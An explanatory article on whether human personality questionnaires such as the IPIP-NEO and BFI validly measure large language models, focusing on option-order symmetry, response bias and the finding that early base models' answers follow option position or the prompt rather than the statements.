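# Can personality questionnaires validly measure personality in large language models? Option-order symmetry and response bias

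## How a personality questionnaire works and how it is given to a language model

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, such as "Start conversations" or "Worry about things", that people rate according to how well each one describes them. Psychologists turn the ratings into scores, which they treat as measures of lasting traits. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Papers then report the scores as the model's personality, describing it as agreeable, conscientious and not very neurotic, for example. Researchers disagree about whether such scores mean anything.

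In this research, "personality" means consistent patterns of behaviour that an observer can quantify. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (Song, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these patterns from emotions, self-awareness and consciousness, and examines only the patterns. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) calls a model's personality "synthetic" for much the same reason. A high extraversion score therefore implies nothing about whether the model feels or experiences anything.

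The meaning of the scores matters because people put them to practical use. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who give chat systems personality-like characteristics, hoping that users will trust them more and find them more engaging. These researchers measure the systems with tests written for people. Computational social scientists apply the same trait categories to models. Serapio-García and colleagues hope that trait scores will also help with safety, since some chatbots have shown unpleasant characters that nobody intended. If the scores don't measure personality, a designer who raises a tutoring system's agreeableness score may have changed only its answers to a questionnaire.

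### Traits and the Big Five

A trait is a characteristic pattern of thought, feeling and behaviour. Noba's *Personality Traits*, a chapter of an open psychology textbook, sets three conditions for a trait. It must be consistent across situations, so that someone talkative at home tends to be talkative at work. It must also be stable over time, so that someone talkative at thirty tends to be talkative at forty. Finally, people must differ in it. Walking on two feet is not a trait because almost everyone does it. Traits are also a matter of degree. Most people score near the middle on extraversion, and "introvert" and "extravert" are loose names for the two ends.

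The usual list of traits is derived from dictionary words. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English words that describe people, on the theory that the language will have a word for any important difference between people. Later psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical technique that reduces many correlated ratings to a few dimensions, to find which words go together. For instance, people who call themselves sociable also tend to call themselves friendly, so one dimension can cover both. The psychologists found five broad dimensions, known as the Big Five. The table gives the Noba chapter's examples of high and low scorers.

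| Trait | A high scorer | A low scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, untraditional | down-to-earth, with narrow interests |
| Conscientiousness | organised, punctual, hardworking | careless, unreliable |
| Extraversion | active, fun-loving, the life of the party | aloof, prefers a quiet evening reading |
| Agreeableness | good-natured, forgiving, helpful | irritable, uncooperative, rude |
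| Neuroticism | insecure, worries constantly about little things | calm, secure, hardy |

Psychologists have also disagreed about whether people have traits. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that behaviour is much less consistent across situations than trait theory requires. For example, a child who cheats on tests may follow every rule in a game. A long dispute followed over whether human traits hold across situations, and a similar question now arises about whether a model's "agreeableness" survives a change of prompt.

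### Items, keys and scores

Research on language models often uses two personality inventories. The longer one, the IPIP-NEO, takes its statements, or items, from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection that anyone may use and alter for free. According to *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built the inventory as a free counterpart to a commercial test, the NEO PI-R. He first looked for items whose answers correlated with the commercial test's scores, then read them for sense and removed near-duplicates, and finally replaced items that made a scale less consistent. The 300 items measure thirty narrow traits, or facets, with ten items each. Each Big Five trait has six facets and therefore sixty items. The shorter inventory, the Big Five Inventory (BFI), has 44 brief phrases such as "I see myself as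 someone who is talkative".

On the BFI and the IPIP-NEO, respondents choose from five ordered options, a format psychologists call a Likert scale. The options run from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly" on the BFI and from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate" on the IPIP-NEO, with a neutral option in the middle of each.

Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. For extraversion, "Am the life of the party" is forward-keyed and "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed. Under IPIP's scoring rule, a forward-keyed item scores from 1 point for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate". The points are reversed for a reverse-keyed item, so a raw rating of $x$ counts as $6 - x$.

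Here is a short extraversion test with six real IPIP items and an invented respondent.

| Item | Key | Answer | Raw rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | forward | Moderately Inaccurate | 2 | 2 |
| Feel comfortable around people | forward | Very Accurate | 5 | 5 |
| Start conversations | forward | Moderately Accurate | 4 | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | Moderately Inaccurate | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
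| Keep in the background | reverse | Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Have little to say | reverse | Very Inaccurate | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

The points add up to 23 on a scale from 6 to 30. Many researchers instead report the average per item, here 23/6, or about 3.8 out of 5. These answers describe a fairly extraverted person who doesn't want to be the centre of a party.

If a respondent ignores the statements and marks "Very Accurate" six times, the forward-keyed items yield 15 points and the reverse-keyed items 3, for a total of 18 and an average of exactly 3. Repeating any other option six times gives the same total. The score looks like that of an ordinary, middling person, and Song and colleagues point out that a model could produce a plausible profile by repeating one option like this. The problem shows in the individual answers, because nobody can sensibly both "start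 conversations" and "have little to say", but it doesn't show in the average.

Balanced keys therefore offer some protection, but inventories differ in how balanced they are. The PhenX Toolkit's *Personality Traits*, a measurement protocol for researchers, reverse-scores 16 of the BFI's 44 items. The inventory's successor, the BFI-2, balances reverse-scored items with forward-scored ones, though Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Measurement of the Big Five via Alternative Formats*, note that answers on its agree–disagree scale can still be affected by some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read.

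IPIP has no standard procedure for giving its items to people. According to its guidance, researchers may reorder the items, reword them, or offer three answer options or seven, because these choices have little effect on the results. Researchers can't assume the same of language models without checking. As a minimum check, Song and colleagues propose testing whether a model chooses the same answer when the options are reordered, a property they call option-order symmetry.

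### Getting an answer out of a model

When a language model is given a questionnaire item, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A researcher then has to decide what counts as the model's answer, the equivalent of the box a person would tick. There are three main ways to do this.

One way to get a model's answer is to compare the probabilities of the options' labels. Song and colleagues used a prompt that presents a statement, such as "You love to daydream", lists five options from "(A). Very Accurate" to "(E). Very Inaccurate", and ends with the words "I choose option". The researcher looks up how probable the model makes "A", "B", "C", "D" and "E" as the next token and records the most probable letter as the answer. If "A" has a probability of 0.30 and every other letter has less, the recorded answer is "Very Accurate", even though 70 per cent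 of the probability went to other tokens. This method also assumes that the model connects the letter "A" with the words printed beside it, an ability researchers call symbol binding.

Another way is to drop the letters and compare the probabilities of the options' own words. The prompt still lists all five options. The researcher then appends each option in turn and computes how probable the model makes that wording. Long options would lose unfairly here, since every extra token multiplies in another number below 1, so Song and colleagues take the $n$-th root of the product for an option of $n$ tokens:

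$$\text{score} = \Big( \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \Big)^{1/n}$$

Suppose "Very Accurate" has two tokens with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, and "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" has five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The plain products are 0.15 and about 0.03, so the short option scores higher. After the correction, the scores are about 0.39 and 0.5, so the long option scores higher. The choice of correction can therefore change which option is recorded as the model's answer.

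The last way is to let the model write a reply and look for the choice in it. This comes closest to ordinary use, and it is often the only option when a company sells access to a model's text but not to its probabilities. It is also the messiest, because models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same item can draw different answers on different runs. Song and colleagues criticise earlier work for this and prefer to record only the most probable answer. That makes a result repeatable but loses how often the model would pick that answer. A model that picks "agree" 51 times in a hundred gets the same mark as one that picks it 99 times.

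Some replies don't choose any of the options. The survey *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers configure many chat models to decline questions about personal opinions and experiences. Researchers have responded by demanding a bare number, rewording the items in the third person plural, or giving the model a role to play. When they could not read the probabilities directly, Serapio-García and colleagues used software that restricts a model's output to the permitted options. These methods all produce a complete set of answers, but forcing a number hides the fact that the model would otherwise have declined, and a model that answers in a role may reveal more about the role than about its usual behaviour.

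Researchers must also choose whether to present each item in a fresh prompt or give the whole questionnaire in one conversation. In a conversation, the model predicts each answer from text that includes its earlier answers, so a run of consistent answers may only be the model continuing a pattern. Serapio-García and colleagues scored every item separately to rule this out.

The kind of model also matters, and a result from one kind is weak evidence about the other. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues a questionnaire as it would any other document, and the "you" in "how accurately this describes you" need not refer to the model. Song and colleagues chose base models to find out whether a personality emerges from text prediction alone. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow requests and hold a conversation. It can usually keep to the format, and it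 answers as the assistant its developers trained it to be. Whatever they taught it about politeness, modesty or how an AI system should talk about itself will affect its ratings.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. A reliable test gives similar scores when someone takes it twice, or takes an equivalent version, and its items agree with one another. The usual index of agreement between items is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of $k$ items,

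$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ across respondents, after the reverse-keyed items have had their points turned round, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total scores.

The formula compares the variance of the total scores with the variances of the individual items. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, so the bracket and alpha are both zero. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the rest, the variance of the total is much larger and alpha approaches 1. Alpha can be negative when items that should agree are negatively correlated. Serapio-García and colleagues call 0.70 acceptable and 0.90 excellent. Goldberg's IPIP-NEO scales averaged 0.80 with human respondents, compared with 0.75 for the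 commercial scales they were modeled on.

Alpha can be high even when items correlate weakly, because it rises with the number of items. If items correlate with one another at only 0.1, six of them give an alpha of about 0.40, but sixty, the number the IPIP-NEO devotes to each Big Five trait, give about 0.87. Alpha also requires variation between sets of answers, and a model that always returns its most probable answer to one fixed prompt produces only one set. Researchers have to create the variation by random sampling, by testing many models or, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, by having one model answer as each of many described people. What alpha describes depends on which method they choose.

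A reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms gives the same reading every morning, whoever stands on it. A questionnaire can fail in a similar way. If three respondents ignore the content of six forward-keyed extraversion items, and one marks 5 throughout, one marks 4 and one marks 2, the items correlate perfectly and alpha is exactly 1, but the scores reflect how readily each person agrees. If three of the items are replaced with reverse-keyed ones, all three respondents score 18, so the totals have no variance and alpha is undefined.

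Test designers sometimes give up this protection. When Johnson shortened the IPIP-NEO to 120 items, he prioritized a high alpha over balanced keys. In that version the four anxiety items, among them "Fear for the worst" and "Get stressed out easily", are all forward-keyed, so a respondent who agrees with everything scores as extremely anxious.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the trait, or "construct", that the test is meant to measure. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so they gather several kinds of indirect evidence. Convergent validity means that a test correlates with other tests of the same trait, as IPIP-NEO extraversion should with BFI extraversion. Serapio-García and colleagues look for a correlation of at least 0.60. Discriminant validity means that the test correlates less with measures of other things. For example, a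 new depression test should correlate far more strongly with an established depression test than with a test of English. Without this second kind of evidence, two tests could agree only because both measure a general readiness to give pleasant answers. Criterion validity means that scores relate to outcomes outside the test as theory predicts. Conscientious people, for example, tend to get better grades and look after their health, so a conscientiousness score unrelated to either would be suspect.

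Psychologists established all this for people. To carry it over to models, a researcher needs measurement invariance, the property that a test relates to its trait in the same way in two populations. More exactly, respondents with the same level of the trait, $\theta$, should have the same probability of giving each answer $X$, whichever population they come from:

$$P(X \mid \theta, \text{person}) = P(X \mid \theta, \text{model})$$

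Without invariance, a score of 4.2 from a model and 4.2 from a person are not the same quantity, and "more agreeable than the average human" has no clear meaning. Both the items and the instructions give reason to doubt that invariance holds. Zierahn and colleagues point to items such as "I leave my belongings around", which can be true or false of a person but hardly of a system without belongings. IPIP's sample form tells respondents to compare themselves with people they know of their own sex and about their own age, and a model has no such acquaintances. Because of these mismatches, the human evidence for a test's validity cannot simply transfer to models, and researchers have to collect new evidence. The mismatches do not prove that a model's answers are meaningless.

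### Three claims about a model's personality

Early studies mostly reported the personality profiles of models. In 2022 Karra and colleagues used a second language model to convert answers into Big Five scores. Song and colleagues object that this mixes the second model's biases into the result. The same year Caron and Srivastava had BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, complete questionnaire items, and Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3 a six-trait inventory. By 2023 several teams were testing ChatGPT, and two of them assigned it the type ENFJ on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular test that personality researchers do not accept, according to Serapio-García and colleagues. The results conflicted from the start. Wen and colleagues found several studies that agreed that models lean towards the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness, whereas the studies that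 Zierahn and colleagues reviewed two years later mostly describe models as agreeable and emotionally stable.

Some of the confusion arises because people use the word "personality" for three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a model has a stable profile by default, that models differ from one another in their traits, and that a model can consistently play a person described to it.

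To have a stable default profile, a model with no assigned role must give similar scores across occasions and wordings. Repeating the questionnaire over time is a weaker test for a model than for a person, because a fixed model with a fixed prompt and no randomness will give identical answers. Changing the context is a stronger test. Zierahn and colleagues cite a dozen studies in which scores changed with the wording of the prompt or other features of the context, and conclude that the evidence undermines any interpretation of the scores as traits that hold across situations.

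Models with stable defaults may not differ from each other, since they might all have the same default. Zierahn and colleagues think this is roughly the case, because model after model scores high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. If so, these tendencies would be more like walking on two feet, which nearly all people do, than like a trait that varies between individuals. But the evidence doesn't quite establish this, because two models can both score above the human average on agreeableness and still differ reliably from each other. To settle the question, a researcher would have to test whether scores vary more between models than within one model from prompt to prompt.

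Many studies show that models can take on a described personality. Zierahn and colleagues list eighteen in which models adjusted their answers to the traits that a prompt assigned, and they count this against the idea of a consistent personality. These results are better treated as evidence neither for nor against one, just as an actor's performances as a miser and a spendthrift don't reveal his own habits with money. Consistent scores under persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a described person, are evidence that the model can maintain that persona. Only tests without an assigned persona provide evidence of how it behaves by default.

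## Option-order symmetry: what the condition requires and why

Option-order symmetry means choosing the same answer when the options are reordered, but researchers have tested several properties under this name. A respondent can satisfy the weakest of them even if reordering the options changes its answer to every item.

### Same answers, same probabilities or same scores

Let $A_i(\pi)$ be the option that a respondent chooses for item $i$ when the options appear in order $\pi$. An option here is a wording, such as "Very Accurate", and not the letter or the place it happens to have. Symmetry of answers requires that

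$$A_i(\pi) = A_i(\pi') \quad \text{for every item } i \text{ and all orders } \pi, \pi'$$

Five options can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, but most studies compare only the usual order and its reverse. Reversal leaves the middle option in place, so a respondent who always picks the third option would answer "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" both times and pass. Detecting this bias requires an order that moves the middle option.

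When answers vary by chance, comparing single answers is misleading. A respondent who says "agree" half the time and "neutral" the other half will contradict itself on half of all repetitions, even if nobody touches the options. The appropriate requirement is then symmetry of probabilities:

$$P(A_i = o \mid \pi) = P(A_i = o \mid \pi') \quad \text{for every option } o$$

This is also the strictest version when the researcher records the model's most probable answer. Suppose "agree" has a probability of 0.95 in one order and 0.55 in the other. The researcher records "agree" both times, even though its probability differs by 40 percentage points between the two orders.

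Symmetry of scores requires only that the average number of points on each trait stays the same when the option order is reversed. It follows from symmetry of answers but does not imply it. Suppose an extraversion scale has one forward-keyed item, "Start conversations", and one reverse-keyed item, "Have little to say". In the usual order, a respondent marks both "Very Accurate" and earns 5 points on the first and 1 on the second. In the reversed order, the respondent marks both "Very Inaccurate" and earns 1 point on the first and 5 on the second. The average is 3 each time, although both answers have changed from one extreme to the other.

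If a trait score changes when the options are reordered, some answers must have changed, but answers can also change without changing the score. Song and colleagues define option-order symmetry for answers but mainly compare the averages and standard deviations of trait scores, so they can miss such changes. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) pools the sixty item scores for a trait under each order and tests whether the two pools differ. That test can also miss changes, since one item may gain the points that another loses.

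### Checks that resemble it

Several other checks look similar but change something else.

| Check | What the researcher changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | the place of each option | "Very Inaccurate" moves from last to first |
| Rewording | the phrasing of the instructions or options | "Very Accurate" becomes "Very much like me" |
| Question order | which items come earlier | the anxiety items move ahead of the extraversion items |
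| Meaning of the numbers | which number stands for agreement | "1 = agree" becomes "1 = disagree" |
| Reverse keying | the statement and its scoring | "Have little to say" replaces "Start conversations" |

A failure under reordering is easier to interpret than a failure under rewording, because reordering keeps the same words while a new phrase may carry a slightly different meaning. Question order can matter only when the respondent sees several items together or remembers earlier ones. Reordering the options also does not change the scoring key, so "Very Accurate" on a forward-keyed item earns 5 points wherever it appears. A researcher who reversed the options but kept scoring by letter would create a false failure.

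Reversing the meaning of the numbers is a separate case because it affects people's answers too. Rammstedt and Krebs (2007), in *Does Response Scale Format Affect the Answering of Personality Scales?*, gave people a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory with an eight-point scale running from a negative pole numbered 1 to a positive pole numbered 8. About three weeks later the same people answered again with the positive pole first. For half of them the positive pole was still numbered 8, and their averages, standard deviations and correlations between answers did not differ from the first time. For the other half the positive pole was now numbered 1, and significant differences appeared in every analysis, apparently because people expect a high number to mean "more".

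Gupta and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that option order and scale direction don't affect people's answers. But one of their three tests on models reverses the scale "1 being agree and 5 being disagree". This is closer to the change that did affect people, so a model that fails the test has not departed from human behaviour.

### Why a reliable self-report needs symmetry

Song and colleagues derive the condition from the practice of giving human tests to models. A researcher who reads a model's score as a personality score assumes the human test works on the model. They argue that, for the test to work, the model's answers should belong to the distribution of human answers and share its properties. Human answers are symmetric, so the model's should be too.

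The requirement that a model's answers look human is too strong. A model could report its tendencies accurately and still differ from people, for instance by not getting tired halfway through 300 items. The argument also depends on human answers being symmetric, which is only roughly true.

A better argument for option-order symmetry, which doesn't rely on comparison with people, is that a trait score should depend on the respondent's trait and as little else as possible. Reordering the options doesn't change the trait, the statement, or the meaning of any answer. If the answer changes anyway, something other than the trait helped determine it. Two orders of the same options are also equivalent versions of one test, so the more a score differs between them, the less reliable it is.

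Someone could accept all of this and still keep the scores from one order because they consider the other order a bad version of the test. People make mistakes on a form in tiny print, but that doesn't make the same form in normal print worthless. To answer this objection, the argument also needs the premise that there is no more reason to treat one order as correct than another. Gupta and colleagues provide such a premise when they point out that self-assessment items have no correct answers against which to check a format.

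I find this premise plausible but not airtight, since a researcher could compare orders by how well the resulting scores predict behaviour.

Survey methodologists favour some response orders over others, but they disagree about which are better. *The direction of the response scale matters* (2019) reports that scales running from agreement to disagreement generally perform better, while Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025), in *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, advise starting with disagreement to avoid inflating agreement. Symmetry is thus necessary when nothing outside the questionnaire favours the order that produced the score. A researcher with good outside evidence might defend a single order, but being customary does not count as evidence for an order.

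### How symmetric human answers are

Robie, Meade and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test of option order on a personality questionnaire, in *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions*. They gave 1,198 Canadian students a 60-item inventory of six traits, one item per page. A quarter saw disagreement first, a quarter saw agreement first, a quarter saw one of these two orders chosen at random for each item, and a quarter saw the five options shuffled for each item. Average scores, answer distributions and the relations between items and traits hardly differed between the groups. Conscientiousness correlated with grades at 0.20, 0.21, 0.23 and 0.18 in the four groups.

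One result seems to contradict this, but it probably reflects where the chosen options stood on the page rather than what the students said about themselves. Each student's answers varied much more from item to item in the shuffled group, with an average standard deviation of 1.39, compared with 1.15 to 1.19 in the other groups. Picking positions from 1 to 5 at random gives a standard deviation of about 1.41, close to the shuffled group's average.

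Robie and colleagues also calculated effect sizes for earlier studies using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, values below 0.2 are small. The average differences between orders ranged from 0.04 to 0.18, except for one outlier of 0.66. That result came from 102 people who answered a translated questionnaire and all saw the agree-first version first, so their earlier answers may have influenced the later ones. Weng and Cheng (2000), in *Effects of Response Order on Likert-Type Scales*, also found that response order had no substantial influence.

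Researchers do find small order effects when they look at individual options and items. *Response-Order Effects for Self-report Questionnaires* (Mackinnon and Wang, 2020) reports on over 63,000 answers from 774 people to items about perfectionism and well-being. People chose "Strongly Disagree" 13 per cent of the time when it came first and 11 per cent when it came last. *Improved Properties of the Big Five Inventory and the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale* (Zhang, Tse and Savalei, 2019) replaced the degrees of agreement with full sentences, ranging from "I am someone who is very talkative" to "I am someone who is very untalkative". Some students saw the sentences in reverse order. Order made a significant difference for nine of the 54 items, and students favoured the options that came first on all nine. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 54 tests, so some of the nine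 effects are probably real.

Yan and colleagues provide the best evidence about individuals, although their 15 items concerned mindfulness and political efficacy, not personality. About 3,000 members of a Dutch panel answered the items, and most answered them again a month later, when half saw the scale in the opposite direction. Ratings converted to a 0-to-1 range averaged 0.567 when the high end came first and 0.551 when the low end did, a difference of about 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

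The correlation between a person's answers on the two occasions was only about 0.57, whichever end of the scale came first. People often fail to repeat their answers for reasons unrelated to order, so no human sample would satisfy exact symmetry of answers. In the researchers' statistical model, the direction of the scale accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the mindfulness answers and 3 per cent in the political ones. A shift of 0.016 in the average is far too small to explain that. People probably react to the direction in different ways that mostly cancel out in the average.

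People's answers are therefore only approximately independent of option order, and the evidence for this concerns groups more than individuals. A fair standard for a model is that changing the order shifts its answers about as little as it shifts people's.

### Two respondents who never read the items

Two imaginary respondents, neither of whom reads the statements, show what the test can and cannot detect. The first-option respondent always picks the option at the top of the list. The constant respondent always picks "Very Accurate", wherever it appears.

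Let $p$ be the share of a trait's items that are forward-keyed. Constant "Very Accurate" earns 5 points on each forward-keyed item and 1 point on each reverse-keyed item, so the average is

$$S_{\text{accurate}} = 5p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 4p$$

Constant "Very Inaccurate" earns 1 and 5 points instead:

$$S_{\text{inaccurate}} = 1p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$$

The table applies these formulas to the Big Five Inventory, using the item counts that Zhang, Tse and Savalei list.

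| Trait | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Score for constant agreement | Score for constant disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8 | 2 | 4.20 | 1.80 |
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 4 | 3.22 | 2.78 |
| Extraversion | 5 | 3 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Agreeableness | 5 | 4 | 3.22 | 2.78 |
| Neuroticism | 5 | 3 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

A respondent that agrees with every item scores as very open, fairly sociable and slightly anxious, and the item counts alone determine these scores.

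When the researcher reverses the options, the first-option respondent's scores move from one column to the other. The change is $(1+4p)-(5-4p) = 8p-4$, which is 2.4 points on openness, about forty times the human shift in the Dutch panel. It is only 0.44 points on conscientiousness, and zero on a perfectly balanced scale, where $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The more balanced the questionnaire, the harder it is to detect this respondent by comparing scores, even though comparing answers would reveal the bias on every item.

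The constant respondent gives identical answers under all 120 orders and passes at every strength. Song and colleagues found real models that did much the same under the usual order, its reverse and three random orders. Rearranging the options cannot reveal this defect, because it lies in how the respondent treats the statements. A researcher has to change the statement instead, for example to one with the opposite meaning, and see whether the answer changes.

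### Strictness, noise and averaging

An obvious complaint is that exact symmetry is too strict. A model may give "agree" a probability of 0.41 and "neutral" 0.40 in one order, and the reverse in the other. The recorded answer changes, but the model has barely moved. When the probabilities are available, a researcher can measure the size of the violation by the share of probability that moves:

$$D_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{o} \big|P(A_i = o \mid \pi) - P(A_i = o \mid \pi')\big|$$

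$D_i$ is 0.01 in the near-tie and 0.40 in the earlier example, where the probability of "agree" fell from 0.95 to 0.55 but the recorded answer stayed the same. Counting changed answers would rank these two cases in the wrong order.

Small violations may also be harmless noise. If reordering moves each answer up or down at random, the errors largely cancel in the average. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point on each of sixty items give the average a standard deviation of only about 0.13. A consistent bias towards the first option does not shrink as items are added. If it raises every rating by $b$ points towards agreement, it adds $b$ on forward-keyed items and subtracts $b$ on reverse-keyed ones, so the trait score shifts by $b(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the proportion of forward-keyed items. The shift is $b$ when every item is forward-keyed and zero when the scale is balanced,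 so a balanced scale hides the bias.

A shift too small to notice in average scores can still change how many people cross a cutoff, so whether it matters depends on how the scores are used. *Testing the Impact of Variations in Administration* examines a ten-item questionnaire on psychological distress, where a score of 30 or more counts as "very high distress". Option order had no detectable effect on total scores or on single items. Yet respondents who saw the options in ascending order reached the threshold at 0.59 times the rate of those who saw them in descending order. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.35 to 1.00.

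The most practical reply is to use both orders and average the results. Suppose that an item's rating would be $x$ without any effect of position, and that position adds $b_1$ in the usual order and $b_2$ in the reversed one. The average is

$$\frac{(x+b_1)+(x+b_2)}{2} = x + \frac{b_1+b_2}{2}$$

The average equals $x$ only if $b_2 = -b_1$, meaning the two effects are equal and opposite. The ends of the scale often make that impossible. A respondent whose rating would be 5 cannot go higher when agreement comes first, but can drop to 4 when disagreement comes first. The average is then 4.5, so averaging pulls strong answers towards the middle.

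For the first-option respondent the average is always

$$\frac{(1+4p)+(5-4p)}{2} = 3$$

on every trait and with any mixture of keys. The result looks like a moderate personality but contains no information about one. The constant respondent's score remains $1+4p$, since there is no position effect to remove.

Real respondents may fall in between. Suppose a model picks the first option on a random fraction $w$ of items and otherwise answers according to its disposition, which alone would give it a score of $s$. Its expected score, averaged over the two orders, is $(1-w)s + 3w$. A model with $s = 4.6$ and $w = 0.6$ would score 3.64, while a model with $s = 4.0$ and $w = 0.1$ would score 3.90. The less extraverted model scores higher because the other one ignored more of the items. A researcher who averages therefore also needs to report how much the answers to each item differed between the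 orders.

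## What happened when the options were reversed for language models

Song and colleagues reversed the options for base models in 2023. Their main results cover five models, from GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) to OPT-30B with 30 billion, and an appendix adds ten more. All of them are far weaker than today's models, so the results are historical, but they still matter because later studies ran into some of the same faults.

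### Base models with lettered options

Each model rated 989 statements from IPIP. Small changes to a prompt can change a base model's answers, and a personality test has no correct answers against which to tune the prompt. Song and colleagues therefore wrote 36 versions, combining three ways of posing the question, three ways of leading into the answer, two layouts, and capitalised or lower-case options. For each model they kept the version with the highest mutual information between statement and answer, estimated from 50 of the items:

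$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of probabilities that the model gives the five options for item $i$, and the entropy $H$ measures how evenly they are spread. $I$ is high when the model puts most of the probability on one option for each item and that option varies between items. It is zero when every item gets the same probabilities. The procedure therefore picked the prompt under which the statement most affected the model's answer, which gave each model a better chance than an arbitrary prompt would have.

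The table shows each model's most frequent answer when the options carried the letters A to E.

| Model | Usual order | Reversed order | Openness score, usual → reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Very Accurate, 74% | Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate, 88% | 3.30 → 2.95 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7B) | Moderately Inaccurate, 79% | Very Inaccurate, 84% | 3.29 → 2.83 |
| OPT-13B | Very Accurate, 87% | Very Inaccurate, 99% | 3.39 → 2.62 |
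| GPT-NeoX-20B | Very Accurate, 99% | Very Inaccurate, 100% | 3.38 → 2.62 |
| OPT-30B | Moderately Inaccurate, 93% | Moderately Accurate, 100% | 2.83 → 3.19 |

None of the five models was symmetric. People who answer such items use all five options, and no option gets more than 30 per cent of their answers. Each model chose a single option about three quarters of the time or more, and the option it chose most often changed with the order.

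The clearest case is GPT-NeoX-20B, which chose "Very Accurate" for 98.89 per cent of the items when that option came first and "Very Inaccurate" for all the items when that option came first. Reversing the options lowered its openness score by 0.76 points, more than ten times the shift of about 0.06 in the Dutch panel of human respondents.

OPT-125M, one of the smallest models, answered "Very Accurate" to every item in the usual order and scored 3.38 on openness. Constant agreement scores $1 + 4p$, where $p$ is the share of forward-keyed items, so $p$ must be about 0.595. A respondent who always picks the first option should then score $5 - 4(0.595) = 2.62$ in the reversed order. The scoring key alone therefore predicts both of the model's openness scores, and the same calculation works for the other traits.

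| Trait | Always first option, usual order | GPT-NeoX-20B, usual order | Always first option, reversed order | GPT-NeoX-20B, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.38 | 3.38 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.10 | 3.06 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Extraversion | 3.28 | 3.23 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Agreeableness | 2.92 | 2.89 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Neuroticism | 3.62 | 3.60 | 2.38 | 2.38 |

The small gaps in the usual order come from eleven items on which the model chose "Moderately Inaccurate" instead, and all ten scores can be explained without assuming that the model has a personality.

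OPT-30B chose "Moderately Inaccurate" for 93 per cent of the items, which scores 2 points on a forward-keyed item and 4 on a reverse-keyed one. Its standard deviations on the five traits still ranged from 0.99 to 1.23, close to the human range of 0.98 to 1.13. A researcher who looked only at averages and standard deviations could therefore mistake OPT-30B's scores for a typical person's.

One model in the appendix, OPT-6.7B, nearly passed the reversal test. It chose "Very Inaccurate" for 94 per cent of the items in the usual order and 98 per cent in the reversed order, so at least 92 per cent of its answers stayed the same even though that option moved from last to first. These two orders alone would have made its answers look independent of option order. But when Song and colleagues shuffled the options so that "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" came last, the model chose that option for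 99.7 per cent of the items.

### Removing the letters

A model might fail with lettered options even if it favours a particular answer, because it lacks the symbol binding needed to express that answer as a letter. Song and colleagues therefore removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the options' wordings.

All five main models now passed by giving the same answer to all or nearly all items, even ones as different as "Trust others" and "Yell at people". Four chose "Very Accurate" for every item, wherever it appeared among the options, and GPT-NeoX-20B chose "Very Inaccurate" almost as uniformly. Some smaller models were less consistent. OPT-125M chose "Very Accurate" for 99.7 per cent of the items in the usual order but only 68 per cent in the reversed one.

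Models given lettered options changed their answers when the order of the options was reversed, while models given unlettered options gave the same answer regardless of the statement. Song and colleagues suspected that the prompt, rather than the statement, largely determined the answer in both cases.

### The blank-statement test

To check this, the researchers deleted the statement and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The models then had to rate how accurately an empty description fit "you", which gave them no reason to prefer any option. They still strongly favored certain options, and the option they chose for the blank also dominated their answers to the real statements.

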